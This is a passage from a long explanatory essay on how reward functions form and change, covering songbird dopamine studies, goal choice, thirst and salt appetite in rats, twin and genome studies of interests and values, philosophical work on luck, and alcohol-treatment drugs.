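All of this evidence came from adult birds hearing artificial mistakes. Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in six young males as they learned to sing, following 25 syllables from day 61 to day 100. They compared how close each attempt at a syllable and the previous eleven were to the version the bird would sing as an adult. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Features that went with high dopamine in one batch of attempts also tended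 to be stronger in attempts hundreds of repetitions later.

Their measure used the bird's own adult song instead of the tutor's, so on its own it can't show that the standard came from the tutor. But they also found that when a bird was learning a sound from the tutor's version of a syllable, dopamine was higher on attempts that contained that sound. In earlier experiments, researchers artificially activated the dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird raised its pitch. This is stronger evidence that dopamine drives the learning than a correlation would be.

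Other experiments make the dopamine signal look less like a pure prediction error. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, confirmed that dopamine follows the quality of each attempt, but found that the brain areas that produce the song can also raise dopamine through another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found a burst of dopamine that moved from later in the song to its start as the song matured. When they suppressed dopamine at the start, the adult song gradually deteriorated. A prediction error should also move towards the earliest sign of a reward, as it does with the tone and the juice. But the start of a song is also the start of a movement, so the burst might have more to do with starting to move.

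*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte et al., 2025) simulates how a songbird's brain could learn a standard and then score itself by it. The simulated circuit receives sounds from the ears and timing signals from the areas that control singing. While the young bird hears its tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the tutor's song, so that the expected sound at each moment produces little activity. When the bird sings, any remaining activity measures how far its song differs from the tutor's. A simple reinforcement learning program trained with this signal learned to copy the songs of real finches. The circuit has no innate copy of any song and gets its reward function from listening.

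The finch still needs innate equipment to do this, and its genes also influence what it learns. In *Mind the gap* (2016), Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the timing of their own species.

### Arbitrary goals

People can adopt a standard much faster than a finch can, and the standard can be arbitrary. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle et al., 2022), volunteers learned which actions to take using unfamiliar images as feedback. The images substituted for rewards, and brain scans showed signals much like those that rewards produce in dopamine circuits.

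In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested whether people learn as well from newly assigned goals as from points. Volunteers had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, each keypress earned a point or no point. In others, it produced one of two abstract images, and just before each try the screen showed which image was the goal and which was not. People learned from the images, but not as well as from points, even when the same pair of images was used throughout the round. They did progressively worse as the number of pairs in a round rose from one to four.

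Molinaro and Collins think that people at first hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. If the goals stay the same, people can reduce them to a rule and apply it without effort. To test this, the researchers used eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill, and made four of them goals. In some rounds, a single feature identified the goals. For example, all the goals might be filled in. In other rounds, people had to consider all three features. The number of goals and how often each one appeared were the same, but people learned better when there was a simple rule. They had apparently learned a small reward function during the experiment.

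However, the volunteers may have found success rewarding, rather than the images themselves. Rigoli raises this problem about psychological tasks in general, since people may pursue an instructed goal only to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. The brain scans don't settle the question, because dopamine circuits also respond to things that predict a reward. The speed of the effect is evidence against ordinary conditioning, since nobody had to see the image followed by something good. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that people already find it rewarding to succeed at whatever they are trying to do.

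*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated success from other rewards by changing the instructions. In most experiments on choice, people have to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the correct answer. Frömer and colleagues sometimes asked for the worst option. How well an option fitted the instruction then explained people's choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was, though the researchers also found separate signals for reward. Some activity that earlier researchers attributed to reward may therefore reflect success at the task.

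### Choosing what to be rewarded for

In these experiments, someone else supplied the goal. Outside the laboratory, people often have to choose their own, and Gershman's *Subjective functions*, from December 2025, asks how they do it. His agent picks a state of the world as its goal and gets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, so choosing a goal means choosing a reward function. The agent needs a way to score possible goals. Gershman calls this higher-level score a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state as well as the task.

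The obvious score is value, but an agent that always chose the goal with the highest value would keep choosing the nearest and easiest one. It would reach the end of a maze and stay there, enjoying its victory over and over. Gershman proposes that it should choose goals by expected prediction error:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

Here V is the value that the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. The second equality holds because each prediction error adds the estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the present one. In the sum, every estimate cancels except the first. (The estimates have to stay still, or nearly still, while the agent does this calculation.)

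Suppose the pianist is considering three goals, with invented values. She can already play a certain scale perfectly, so its value and her estimate of it are both 0.9, and U = 0. A concerto is far beyond her, so its value and her estimate are both 0, and U is 0 again. A new piece is worth 0.6 if she practises, but she expects only 0.2, so U = 0.4 and she chooses the piece. As she learns it, her estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to 0 and she looks for something else. If she had overestimated the piece at 0.8, U would have been −0.2 and she would have avoided it. Gershman suggests that such overestimates may help to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing, which could bring bad news.

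An agent that cared only about being pleasantly surprised would have no preference among things it had already mastered. Gershman therefore allows a mixture of value and surprise, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the mastered scale is still worth 0.45 to the pianist.

If people can choose their own rewards, why don't they make everything rewarding and do nothing? Gershman answers that their expectations would soon catch up, and expected prediction error would be 0 everywhere. They could stay surprised by learning more slowly, but then they would get less value.

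Some of his best evidence comes from children. Experimenters brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. When asked to get a pencil, most of the children took an easy one, but when getting the pencil was a game, they preferred the high ones. In a similar experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral on the floor. Children who had to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those who were playing followed the spiral. The children pursued both kinds of goal sensibly, but the goals they set themselves were more challenging. Adults also set themselves challenging goals, and Gershman mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

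These findings fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. For example, people may enjoy jumping because vigorous movement is innately rewarding. Gershman says that his framework isn't yet a complete algorithm, and that researchers still have to test whether it predicts which goals people choose. Under the theory, people still don't choose everything they find rewarding. The pianist chooses the piece, but she didn't choose to like being pleasantly surprised. Her reward function changes whenever she changes her goal, but the rule she uses to choose goals stays the same.

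### A glass of water

Thirst shows more simply how a rule can stay the same while rewards change. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out a precise version of the idea that reward depends on the body's needs. The body has a set point for each of several quantities, such as water, salt or temperature. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points. Reward is the fall in drive:

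reward = drive before − drive after

A fixed reward function can make the same drink of water rewarding, neutral or unpleasant, depending on how much water the body already has. Suppose the set point for water is 10, drive is the squared distance from it, and reward is the reduction in drive. At a level of 4, drive is 6² = 36. Drinking two units raises the level to 6 and lowers drive to 4² = 16, so the reward is 20. At a level of 9, the same drink raises the level to 11 and drive stays at 1, so the reward is 0. At a level of 10, it raises drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4.

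An animal with this reward function and a discount factor below 1 will behave as if it were trying to keep its drive as low as possible over time. Discounting is essential because without it, the rewards would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, and it wouldn't matter whether the animal drank now or stayed thirsty for a week first. The theory also explains why animals prepare in advance. In one simulation, an animal learned to shiver at a bell that came before a spell of cold.

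In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed how quickly a change in the body can alter what attracts an animal. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in the mouth. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium, which the rats had never experienced before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and gnawed it, even though they hadn't tasted the salt again and had only bad memories of it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites a related experiment from 2009, in which salt-deficient rats also began to want salt before they had tasted it in that state.

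If the rats had only stored a value for the lever and updated it with each prediction error, the lever should have stayed repulsive until they had tasted the salt and found it good. Their brains must instead have combined what the lever predicted with what their bodies lacked. This is good evidence for a reward system that takes the state of the body as an input. But rats don't adjust this way to every need. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full and tested them with no food for pressing. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only in a test where pressing did produce food, after learning from a few tries that food wasn't worth much on a full stomach.

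### Can any reward function count as fixed?

The thirsty animal's reward function stays fixed because it takes the level of water as an input, and the same trick works for anything. Let θ be whatever decides which reward function someone has at the moment: how thirsty they are, the song they have memorised, the goal they are pursuing. Write R_θ(s) for the reward that a state s gives them under those conditions. Now define a new function

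R*(s, θ) = R_θ(s)

which takes both as inputs. R* never changes, however much θ does. Two finches with different tutors have the same R* and different memories. A volunteer who learns from one image in the morning and another in the afternoon has the same R* all day.

Gershman points out that any agent that chooses its goals, including the kind in his own theory, can be rewritten as an ordinary agent with one reward function and a larger set of states. He thinks that having a baby radically changes what a person finds rewarding, but even this could count as a fixed function that takes parenthood as an input. He prefers to keep goals separate because an agent that has settled on a goal has far fewer states to consider. The disadvantage is that the agent may persist with a bad goal, as people are known to do.

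The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the same approach in 1977, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes with the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their account, a person who listens to more and more classical music has a constant taste for musical appreciation, and listening builds a skill that produces more appreciation from each hour. They recommended assuming constant tastes as a way of doing economics. An economist who can't say "tastes changed" has to look for a change in prices, incomes or skills, which other people can check.

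If a reward function can take any input, the claim that the human reward function is fixed explains nothing about people, because it would be true of every possible person. For example, a man who loved opera until the first of May and football from then on, for no reason, would still have a fixed reward function, with the date as one of its inputs.

The interesting questions are how simple the innate part is and what it can detect. An innate rule such as "memorise the song of the adult near you, then prefer sounds that match it" is far shorter than a list of every song a finch might hear, and a circuit like the one Gong and colleagues simulated could carry it out. The experiment with foster parents shows that the genes also specify something about timing. Byrnes and the researchers who study goals could agree that R* is fixed in people and still disagree about what it contains. Byrnes expects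 to find perhaps hundreds of innate drives, each with its own trigger. A person might instead have fewer drives and a general ability to treat almost any goal as a reward.

Experiments can also reveal what the innate part can detect. Of the two rats at their levers, one kept wanting a signal for sugar that had made it sick, while the other changed its mind about salt immediately. The contrast makes more sense as evidence about which information reached the systems evaluating the levers. Information about the sodium shortage reached whatever system evaluated the salt lever, but information that sugar now caused sickness apparently didn't reach, or didn't fully reach, whatever system evaluated the sugar signal. Approval is still the hard case for humans, though Byrnes thinks a few crude detectors can pick it up indirectly.

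Zaremba's "mostly stay fixed" is also a claim that evidence could refute if it is about θ, because it then means that the learned inputs to an adult's rewards seldom change much. Rigoli cites a large body of research finding that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them, although a radical life change can shift them. This partly supports Zaremba, but Byrnes thinks that the values people state are mainly what they are comfortable saying about themselves and may have little influence on what they do. A person could give the same survey answers for forty years while what rewards them changes greatly.

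### How money becomes an end

Zaremba's example of a learned reward function is wealth, which either remains a means to other things or becomes something people want for itself. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner conjectured that money is an especially powerful learned reward because it has come with many different primary rewards. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea modest support at best. He suggests instead that money gains its value by working in many different settings, but nobody has properly tested this idea either.

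Byrnes's model explains how money could start to feel like an end. For most of someone's life, a rising bank balance has come before good things or relief from bad ones, so the thought of a higher balance has a positive valence. No innate drive corrects this, because none responds to bank balances. Sotala proposes that human values in general are like this. He sees them as concepts that cover many situations in which people have received rewards, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. The experiment with the tone may also be relevant, because the animals kept responding to the signal that was furthest from the food, and a bank balance is also far removed from food.

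To test whether wealth has become an end for someone, one would have to do to money what the experimenters did to sugar water, and see whether the person still wanted more when it could buy nothing they wanted. A billionaire who keeps working seems to be an example, but money also brings status and influence. If those are rewarding, the billionaire may still be treating money as a means. A person who hoards in secret, lives poorly and has no plans for the money would be a clearer case, though even a hoarder may be keeping it to feel safe.

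*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much can go wrong when a means acquires even a small reward of its own. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching their choices, but its example also works for a person. Suppose someone spends most of their time in ordinary life, which has a reward of 0. Occasionally they can earn money, which is unpleasant and has a reward of −1 per step. Spending it on what they were saving for gives a reward of 20 and returns them to ordinary life. If a round takes 100 steps, one of them spent earning, they get 19 per round, or 0.19 per step. If earning comes to feel slightly good, with a reward of 1 instead of −1, a round gives 21, or 0.21 per step, but earning without ever spending gives 1 per step, so they never spend. By the original rewards, they now get −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

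Whether this person has made a mistake depends on which rewards count. If only innate rewards count, they have confused a predictor with the thing it predicts, and a better learner would eventually notice the error. Zaremba's remark that maximising wealth may be futile would then make sense. But if earning has become rewarding in itself, they are getting the most reward they can, and anyone who calls their life futile needs some other standard, such as satisfaction.

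## How much of what a person cares about is settled by chance at birth?

Zaremba said chance at birth is why some people care more about building things and others care more about looking after people. He is a builder himself. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he started chemistry classes in his second or third year of school and did every experiment in the book. He then moved on to explosives, which give "a clear reward signal" because it is obvious whether they worked. He also gave up mathematics for a while after a teacher told him he was dumb.

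Chance could have shaped these interests before he was born or afterwards. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a couple could have about 70 trillion genetically different children, even ignoring the pieces that paired chromosomes swap. Brains also grow with some random variation, which biologists call developmental noise, so even genetic copies in the same surroundings turn out differently. Accidents of experience, such as a good chemistry class or an unkind teacher, come later. Zaremba's claim is about the genes and the noise. Researchers can't tell from his life alone how much these matter, because they can't see how he would have turned out with a different teacher, but they can make a close comparison by studying identical twins.

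### Comparing twins

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they enjoy building things. The answers correlate at 0.50 in identical pairs and 0.27 in fraternal pairs. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's answer predicts the other's perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all.) Write A for heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. C is the share that comes from the shared environment, meaning anything besides genes that makes twins alike, such as their parents' habits. E is the remainder. Then:

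- Identical pairs: A + C = 0.50
- Fraternal pairs: ½A + C = 0.27

Subtracting one from the other gives ½A = 0.23, so A = 0.46. That leaves C = 0.04 and E = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. *Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equations, which are named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer.

Researchers usually call E the "non-shared environment". It includes everything that makes identical twins from one home differ. Different friends and teachers are part of it, as the name suggests, but so is developmental noise, even if it happened in the womb. Measurement error also counts, because someone who ticks "like" today may tick "indifferent" next week.

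If the effects of genes simply add up, only half of the heritability of 0.46, or 0.23, comes from the random draw of parents' genes that makes siblings differ. The other half reflects differences between families, since some couples have more of the relevant genes to pass on.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, so these numbers don't describe any single person. Nobody can say, for example, that 46 per cent of Zaremba's love of building came from his genes. If genes made everyone enjoy sugar equally, the heritability of enjoying sugar would be zero, because there would be no differences to explain. A reward can therefore be entirely innate without being heritable in this sense.

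### Builders, carers and what they value

In 2015, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko combined 62 sets of results from more than 100,000 people and found that personality had an average heritability of 40 per cent. The estimate was 47 per cent in twin studies but 22 per cent in family and adoption studies.

Zaremba's example is closer to what psychologists call vocational interests, which they measure with long questionnaires about jobs and activities. Researchers at Michigan State University (2026) followed more than 8,000 adults for 11 years and found that these interests predicted how their work, relationships and community life turned out.

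Betsworth, Bouchard and colleagues (1994), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Vocational Interests*, combined data on twins who grew up together, twins who grew up apart, adoptive families and biological families. They scored everyone on the same 25 scales, including mechanical activities, science, teaching and social service. On average, genetic differences accounted for 36 per cent of the variation and the shared environment for 9 per cent, leaving 55 per cent. When people fill in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores on a typical scale correlate at 0.81, so roughly 19 of those 55 percentage points may be measurement error. The other 36 or so would reflect real differences between identical twins, about the same share as genes.

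*Heritability of Interests* (1993) put the genetic share higher. It studied work and leisure interests in 924 pairs of twins who grew up together and 92 pairs who grew up apart, and attributed about half of the variation to genes, or two thirds of the variation that stays stable over time.

Heritability estimates for personal values vary much more. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies and found significant heritabilities from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Altruism, the value closest to Zaremba's carers, may be near the bottom of the range. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* cites a study of work values in twins raised apart, which put heritability at 18 per cent for altruism and 56 per cent for achievement. Character strengths, which include kindness and curiosity, also show some genetic influence. *Genetic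 and Environmental Influences on the Positive Traits* found such influence on 21 of 24 strengths, but its sample of 336 middle-aged twins was too small to give precise figures.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, tested whether parents influence their children's values, using 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Participants rated how similar they were to people in short descriptions, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do. Parents and children had somewhat similar values, mainly because they shared genes, and there was no evidence that parents had passed on values in any other way. The largest influence was again whatever the twins did not share. Children of this age are still forming their values and may not describe them reliably, which would also make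 twins look less alike.

### How meaningful a life feels

de Vries, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-by-Crisis Interaction for Optimism and Meaning in Life*, studied Dutch twins before the COVID-19 pandemic and during the first lockdown. Before the pandemic, the twins rated how far they agreed with the statement "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". The heritability of their answers was 32 per cent, just below the range of 33 to 52 per cent from earlier studies. During the lockdown, it was 25 per cent.

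This fall could have happened even if genetic differences contributed as much variation as before. Suppose they contribute 32 units of variation and everything else contributes 68, so heritability is 32 per cent. If the lockdown affects people very differently, raising the contribution of everything else to 96 units, heritability falls to 32 ÷ 128, or 25 per cent. The question also had different wording in the lockdown survey, which could account for some of the change. Answers from the same people before and during the pandemic correlated at only 0.36, so a single answer is a poor guide to anything fixed at birth.

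Heritability also depends on which people the researchers compare. Røysamb and colleagues simulated twins in 157 countries, using real national averages for well-being, from about 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. Within each country, they set heritability at 38 per cent and the effect of the shared environment at zero. When they pooled the countries, the correlations rose to 0.50 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, because both members of a pair lived in the same country. Falconer's equations then gave 32 per cent for heritability and 18 per cent for the shared environment. A twin study in Finland can't detect the effect of living in Finland, and studies of interests and values within one country likewise can't detect what everyone there learns to care about.

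The research on meaning is also limited as evidence for Zaremba's claim because it measures how meaningful people find their lives, not what makes them meaningful. An engineer and a nurse could both rate their lives 6 out of 7 while finding meaning in different things. Even if genes affect how easily people find meaning, they may not affect where people find it.

### Are the twin estimates too high?

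Critics of twin studies object that identical twins may be more alike than fraternal twins for reasons other than their genes. Identical twins spend more time together, and people treat them more similarly. The equations double any error of this kind. If similar treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation in the worked example from 0.45 to 0.50, the true heritability would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.27) = 0.36 instead of the estimated 0.46.

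A second objection is that families pass on culture as well as genes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that cultural transmission can produce the same pattern of resemblance between relatives as genetic transmission. To tell the two apart, researchers need data on families separated by adoption or fostering.

Betsworth and colleagues compared the interests of twins raised together and apart, with mixed results. On the six broadest scales, the typical correlation was 0.48 for identical twins raised together, 0.31 for identical twins raised apart, and 0.07 for fraternal twins raised apart. This is good evidence that genes affect interests, but with only 59 pairs of identical twins raised apart, the 0.31 could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

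Comparisons of parents and children suggest a much smaller genetic effect. The interests of parents and their biological children correlated at 0.15, and those of parents and their adopted children at 0.10, so sharing half of their genes seems to have added only 0.05. One explanation is that interests depend on combinations of genes. Identical twins share every combination, but a parent passes on only half of their genes and so may not pass on a whole combination. Betsworth and colleagues attributed 24 of their 36 genetic points to such combinations. If they are right, two builders could easily have a child who wants to be a nurse. But an environment that only identical twins share would produce a similar pattern, and the two explanations are hard to separate for twins who grew up together. Either could also explain the gap that Vukasović and Bratko found for personality.

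Genome studies avoid the problem by not relying on twins. They examine common genetic variants in very large numbers of people and estimate how much of the variation in a trait those variants together explain. *Genetic associations with educational fields* (Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues, 2025) examined the fields in which 463,134 people in Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had specialised. Two dimensions together captured 64 per cent of the genetic differences between fields. One ran from engineering and natural sciences to education and health care, and the other from practical fields to abstract ones. The first almost exactly matches Zaremba's contrast, though the study did not ask participants about their interests.

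But the effects were small. Common variants accounted for an average of 7 per cent of the variation in whether people chose a given field, from 3 per cent for health and welfare to 14 per cent for natural sciences. The average fell to 4 per cent after adjustment for years of education. When Cheesman and colleagues used the variants to predict the fields of 36,501 other people, their best genetic score explained about 0.5 per cent of the variation. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, found a similarly small effect for meaning in life. They analysed about 108,000 answers to a question about how meaningful people found their lives, and common variants accounted for 6.2 per cent of the variation. Many of the same variants were also associated with happiness.

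Cheesman and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because the method misses rare variants and combinations of genes. A person's field of study is also a cruder measure of interest than a questionnaire. The true heritability of an interest in things or people probably lies in the wide range between the genome estimates and the twin estimates.

The best test of the genetic draw compares people with their own parents, because chance determines which of the parents' variants a child receives. Cheesman and colleagues did this for 17,705 people and found effects of about the same size as in the larger sample. With fewer people, though, only the results for engineering and for arts and humanities were statistically significant.

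A child's sex, which normally depends on whether the sperm happens to carry an X or a Y chromosome, predicts field of study far better than any of these scores. In the genome study, men received 84 per cent of engineering qualifications and women received 88 per cent of those in health and welfare. Most of the twin estimates leave this out, because researchers adjust for sex before they compare twins. But sex could strongly affect what people study without changing what they find rewarding. Cheesman and colleagues point to stereotypes that steer children early on and to teachers whose biases favour boys in science and technology. Genes can also work through other people, for instance when adults encourage a sociable child to become a teacher. The effect of chance at conception on what someone cares about may therefore depend on the people they meet after birth.

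### Copies that turn out differently

Twin studies can't separate developmental noise from experience, but animal experiments can come closer. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues let flies with clipped wings walk between two black stripes that they could see but never reach. Some flies walked back and forth in nearly straight lines, while others wandered, and each fly tended to keep its own style. Breeding the flies to be genetically almost identical didn't remove the differences.

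The researchers traced these differences to a group of visual neurons that is wired somewhat differently on the two sides of the brain. Flies vary in how lopsided this wiring is, and they don't inherit the variation from their parents. The more lopsided the wiring was, the more directly the fly walked towards the stripes. This relationship disappeared when the researchers silenced the neurons, and flies walked more directly when the researchers made the wiring lopsided artificially. This is strong evidence that an accident of growth can cause a lasting difference in behaviour.

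The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. In 2017, David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf put newborn clones into separate, nearly identical tanks and found that they still developed consistent differences in behaviour. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues later tracked clones from birth and reported in 2022 that differences on the first day predicted behaviour ten weeks later. Experience in the tank can hardly explain differences on the first day, although some fish may have received more nourishment from their mothers before birth.

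In 2013, Julia Freund, Gerd Kempermann and colleagues released 40 inbred mice into a large enclosure with several levels to explore. Over three months, the mice differed more and more in how much they roamed, and those that roamed more grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They all had the same enclosure, but a mouse that started out slightly bolder would have seen more of it. Small differences at birth could have led to different experiences, which then made the differences larger. If human interests develop this way, it may be impossible to say how much of a person's interests was already present at birth.

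### A random reward or a random starting point?

These animals may not have differed in what they found rewarding. The flies differed in a circuit for vision. Zaremba makes the more specific claim that reward functions themselves vary at random. Chance differences in other parts of the learner could also lead people to pursue different things.

For example, a difference in what two people care about could come from their first guesses about what is rewarding. Imagine identical twins with exactly the same reward function, in which an hour of building gives a reward of 1 and an hour of caring for someone gives 1.5. Each twin always chooses the activity with the higher estimated reward, then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward received. By chance, Ana starts with estimates of 0.2 for building and 0.1 for caring, and Ben starts with the reverse. Ana builds, and her estimate for building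 rises to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. She never tries caring, because her estimate for it stays at 0.1. Ben always chooses caring, and his estimate for it rises towards 1.5. An observer would conclude that one twin was born a builder and the other a carer.

Programmers know that random starting points can change their results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the same program ten times to make a simulated animal run. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets the program's starting point and its later random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that they could have come from two different methods.

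People can also differ in ability. Suppose success at anything gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. A child who succeeds at 8 out of 10 building projects but calms a crying baby only half of the time will come to prefer building, and a child with the opposite talents will come to prefer caring for babies, even though both have the same reward function. There is some evidence for this kind of explanation. Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2021), in *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) and Vocational Interests*, start from the idea that people are drawn to what they do well. Among 768 pairs of twins, people whose personalities the researchers interpret as socially effective were more interested in social occupations, and part of this link was genetic. *Heritability of Interests* proposes that genes influence aptitudes and personality, which then guide how interests develop.

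Interest questionnaires can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Someone who has never held a spanner can still say whether they would like to be a mechanic, but the answer is an estimate of a reward they haven't had. A better test would be to let people properly try the alternative. If Ana cares for someone twice, her estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and then to 1.15, which is higher than the 1 she gets from building, so she comes to prefer caring. If her reward function had given caring only 0.5, no amount of trying it would have made it her favourite. Twin studies don't include this test, so even a perfect estimate of heritability wouldn't show that reward functions differ at birth.

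### "I care about this only because I was born this way"

People who learn that chance helped form their interests may wonder whether they have any reason to keep them. Philosophers have discussed two versions of this worry, one about what people deserve and one about what they should believe.

In his essay "Moral Luck" (1979), Thomas Nagel used the term constitutive luck for luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, abilities and temperament. People usually think nobody deserves blame for what they can't control. But they also think less of someone for being envious or cold, even if that person can't help the feelings and behaves perfectly through great effort of will. Nagel thought people hold both attitudes deeply and that the two conflict. If we stop judging people for anything luck has shaped, there may be nothing left to judge. The division between A, C and E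 makes no difference to this argument, because nobody chooses their genes, their parents, the wiring of their brain or their first teacher.

Nicholas Rescher objected that luck has to happen to someone, and before a person exists, there is nobody to be lucky or unlucky in the temperament they get. This is fairly convincing for genes, since a very different set of genes would arguably have produced a different child. It is less so for developmental noise. If a few neurons had connected differently, the same child would presumably have been born, perhaps with other interests.

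Nagel's problem is mainly about praise and blame, and few people would blame Zaremba for liking to build things. Doubts about one's own interests are closer to the worry that chance shapes our beliefs. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that most Harvard students learned to reject. He realised that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, although his choice of university had nothing to do with whether the distinction was sound.

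Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) argues that discovering that chance shaped a belief should lower your confidence in it only if the discovery gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself. If you learn that you believe a bridge is safe because a coin came up heads, you have such a reason, since a coin flip has no bearing on whether a bridge is safe. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that you need independent reason to think you are reliable, because nobody could meet it for their most basic beliefs. For example, people can't show that their senses are reliable without using them.

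Roger White argued in 2010 that the origin of a belief often matters less than it seems to, and that the real challenge comes from disagreement. Suppose one identical twin is an engineer and the other a nurse, and each thinks the other is wasting their life. Each knows that someone with the same genes and upbringing came to the opposite view, which gives both a reason to be less sure. If they agree that both lives are worthwhile and simply prefer different ones, they don't disagree, so neither has this reason for doubt.

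Vavova's rule has the odd consequence that the deepest influences can be the hardest to object to, because the more of someone's outlook an influence has shaped, the less they have left to judge it by. This matters most for arguments about how evolution shaped the values of the whole species. The effects of chance at birth vary from person to person, so someone can at least compare views with people whose luck was different.

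The rule also applies differently depending on what chance affected. If Ana's reward function gives more reward for building, learning that this was an accident gives her no reason to think she has made a mistake, because a preference isn't true or false. But her estimate of how rewarding something will be can be wrong. If she avoids caring for people because of a random first guess she has never checked, learning that the guess was random is a good reason to doubt it, and she can test it by spending some time looking after someone.

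## Can people change what rewards them, and why would they want to?

If Ana tries caring for people and finds that she likes it, she had only underestimated how rewarding it would be. But suppose she does it for a year, still finds building more rewarding, and wishes she didn't. Her estimates are already accurate, so more experience won't help, and she would have to change what rewards her.

Doctors can come close to changing what rewards people with addictions, and they have sometimes done the same to other patients by accident. It is hard to tell exactly what they have changed. When a treatment makes someone drink less, alcohol may have become less rewarding, the person may expect less reward from it, or they may find it as appealing as ever but have more self-control. Most trials only count drinks, so researchers have to infer which of these happened from other evidence.

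### Medicines for drinking

Alcohol makes the brain release its own opioids, and the drug naltrexone blocks the receptors those opioids act on. People who drink after taking naltrexone tend to enjoy the alcohol less. In 2010, Susanne Rösner and colleagues pooled 50 trials of naltrexone and similar drugs, with 7,793 patients in total. Compared with a placebo, naltrexone lowered the risk of heavy drinking by 17 per cent and the share of days on which patients drank by about 4 percentage points. These effects are small, perhaps because opioids supply only part of alcohol's reward.

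Naltrexone is a fairly clear case of changing a reward, but the reward a drinker has learned to expect falls only gradually. Suppose a drink used to give a reward of 1 and gives 0.4 with the drug, and the drinker corrects their estimate by half of the error after each drink. They expect 1 from the first drink on the drug, 0.7 from the second and 0.55 from the third. In this simple model, a patient who takes naltrexone but never drinks keeps expecting 1 from a drink.

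Disulfiram can make drinking less appealing without changing the patient's reward function. It stops the body from fully breaking down alcohol, so a patient who drinks soon flushes and feels sick. The patient always found nausea unpleasant, but now drinking causes it, and patients who know this expect a drink to be less rewarding.

Disulfiram seems to deter drinking mainly because people expect it to make them ill. In 1986, Richard Fuller and colleagues reported on 605 American veterans who had spent a year on a full dose, on a dose too small to make them ill, or on none. About the same share of each group stayed sober all year. Among the men who did drink, those on the full dose drank on 49 days, compared with 75 for those on the small dose and 87 for those on none. When Marilyn Skinner and colleagues pooled 22 trials in 2014, disulfiram worked well if patients knew whether they were taking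 it and had no effect if they didn't. That makes sense, because someone who might be taking disulfiram has much the same reason to avoid alcohol as someone who knows they are.

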